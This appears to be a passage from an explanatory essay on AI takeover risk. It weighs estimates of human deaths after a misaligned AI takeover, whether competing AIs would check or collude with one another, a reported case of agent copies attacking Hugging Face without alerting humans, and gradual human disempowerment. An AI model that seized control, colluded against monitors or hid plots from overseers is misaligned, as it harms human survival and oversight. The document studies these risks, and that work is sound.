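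If an AI took over, Christiano thought there was about a 50 percent chance that billions of people would die. He estimated that killing people would increase the resources the AI could eventually get by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year. Since the AI would lose so little by sparing people, even a tiny preference for or against human survival could determine whether it did.

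He pointed out that people spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on things they care about only a little. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and we spend much more than that on preserving the environment, for example. An AI might care a similarly small amount about people, since they created it and it had dealt with them. Another participant argued that an AI could prevent people from building a rival superintelligence without killing them, because several superintelligent police for every person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

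Soares replied that making an AI care even a little about humans is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but it might then replace us with an improved imitation. Similarly, people who want to preserve nature might keep the forests but redesign the animals so that they no longer suffered. Soares did not count this as human survival.

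Ryan Greenblatt tried to combine considerations like these into an overall estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, the expected death toll is about half of the people then alive, and the chance of human extinction is about 25 percent. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

He estimates the chance of extinction from each of the main threats he considers: about 15 percent from industrial expansion, 4 percent from AI systems that actively want to kill people, and 5 percent from the takeover itself. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that the AIs will have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would reward them for it. He sees a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Together, these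 two estimates give about a 70 percent chance that the AIs have such a motive and that it is enough.

One reader of the notes put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If that chance is 15 percent instead of 85 percent, and everything else stays the same, the chance of a sufficient motive falls from about 70 percent to 12 percent. Neither figure is based on measurements.

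The same reader gave an example that shows a problem with comparing only percentages. Suppose an AI loses 1 unit of utility for every person it kills and gains 1,000 for every star it can use. It would lose 8 billion units by killing all 8 billion people, so it would give up at most 8 million stars to spare them. If sparing them requires giving up one billionth of the stars it can reach, the AI will spare them only if it can reach fewer than 8 million billion stars, which is the number in 80,000 galaxies of 100 billion stars each.

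An AI's slight concern for people is therefore more dependable if the AI devotes a fixed share of its resources to them than if it assigns them a fixed value. Christiano's comparison with human spending assumes something like a fixed share. We don't know which kind of concern, if either, training would produce.

Christiano agreed that an AI's slight concern for humans may not protect them if AI systems are fighting each other. If an AI's industry doubles every month, an AI that waited a month to keep the Earth livable would have half the industry of a rival that didn't. He considered such a conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He also thought that weak AI systems might kill many people while trying to take over, and that an AI might want something incompatible with human life, such as turning the Earth into a giant data center.

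Survival would not give people much influence either. An AI that spent one billionth of its resources on people would value them as ends, if only slightly, but its other goals would shape almost everything else. In his 2026 lectures, Christiano said a takeover would end human self-determination even if people survived.

### One AI far ahead, or many AIs

If a fast takeoff put one AI far ahead of all the others, what happened to people would depend entirely on that AI's goals. No rival could force it to abandon people if it cared about them even a little, or stop it from using their land if it didn't.

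If many AIs had similar capabilities, each might limit what the others could do. An AI that attacked people could lose the trust of its trading partners or give its rivals an excuse to join forces against it. Some of the AIs might also care about people. Suppose one AI among 100 does, and it controls 1 percent of all resources. If the others would spare people in exchange for a billionth of all resources, it could provide that with a ten-millionth of its own. But this works only if the AIs keep their agreements. Greenblatt notes that a slight concern for people might not be enough if many AIs were competing in an industrial race and could not coordinate.

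If the AIs coordinate too well, they might cooperate against people. Suppose ten AIs monitor each other, and each has a 50 percent chance of detecting and reporting a plot. If their failures are independent, the plot goes unreported about 0.1 percent of the time. If they are copies that always react in the same way, it goes unreported half the time, the same as with a single monitor.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model, and METR found none that alerted a human. The case shows that having many agents is not enough to make them check one another, though it doesn't show that AIs from different companies would cooperate as easily.

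A better test would use systems with different developers, training and goals, and would reward them for reporting one another. If 100 AIs know about a plot and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. A small amount of honesty could therefore make a large conspiracy difficult, if it occurs independently in different systems and people can understand the reports.

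People may struggle to understand the AI systems that a fast takeoff produces. BetaKit reports Christiano's view that, if progress since 2018 is a guide, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. People would then need AI to check what other AIs reported, and the AIs doing the checking might be plotting with the ones they checked.

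Even if the AIs kept each other in check, this would mainly protect the AIs. They might divide up the world peacefully without giving people any of it. For people to benefit, at least some powerful AIs would have to value them, or people would need enough power to be worth bargaining with.

### Whether a slow takeoff protects human goals

A slow takeoff would give people time to correct their mistakes, but Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control even without any sudden increase in capability, as companies, governments and culture come to depend less on them. This account does not assume that AI systems coordinate or seek power.

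These institutions serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers receive about 60 percent of national income. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and widespread voluntary cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated workers and motivated armies encouraged governments to invest in schools and extend political rights.

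Human goals are already means as well as ends, because companies and governments have practical reasons to serve people. If AI did almost all the work, they would lose many of those reasons. For example, a government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to voters. It might also be able to use AI to influence what they believed.

People could become powerless without anyone deciding to make them so. A company that insisted on human approval for every investment might lose business to one that let AI decide in seconds. Students might stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, and employers might stop training people, making both more dependent on AI. Companies that profited from the shift to AI could use their money to push laws and public opinion toward more of it.

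Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer but have less influence. If human income doubled while the economy grew 100-fold, people's share would fall to a fiftieth of what it had been. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. A family whose income doubled from $50,000 to $100,000 could no longer afford its food, housing and energy if their total cost rose from $20,000 to $120,000.

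The early signs might be reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first, as AI makes people more productive, and then collapse before AI can do every task. A government that waited for wages to fall would act after many workers had already lost their bargaining power.

This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. An AI that valued everyone's welfare might help more than one that only followed its owner's instructions, because it could refuse to harm people for profit. But businesses might prefer the more obedient system, especially if their competitors were using it.

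In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it down, such as organized resistance. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could lead to strikes, new laws or serious conflict before such AI exists. Jedlička calls a sudden social change of this kind a social singularity.

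Jedlička's criticism is partly fair. People have often resisted new technologies, and it would be strange if they accepted the loss of their jobs and political influence without a fight. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the process and work together to stop it. They answer that pressure in one area makes it harder to resist in another. For example, companies that make money from AI can spend it on influencing the government. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect opposition, but not to expect it to succeed. A conflict could even increase dependence on AI if each side used AI to gain an advantage.

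The chance of success would depend partly on when people acted. A general strike would stop 90 percent of the work if AI did 10 percent of it, but only 5 percent if AI did 95 percent. A slow takeoff would give people more time to act before they lost the power to stop most work, while a takeoff lasting days or months might not give them enough.
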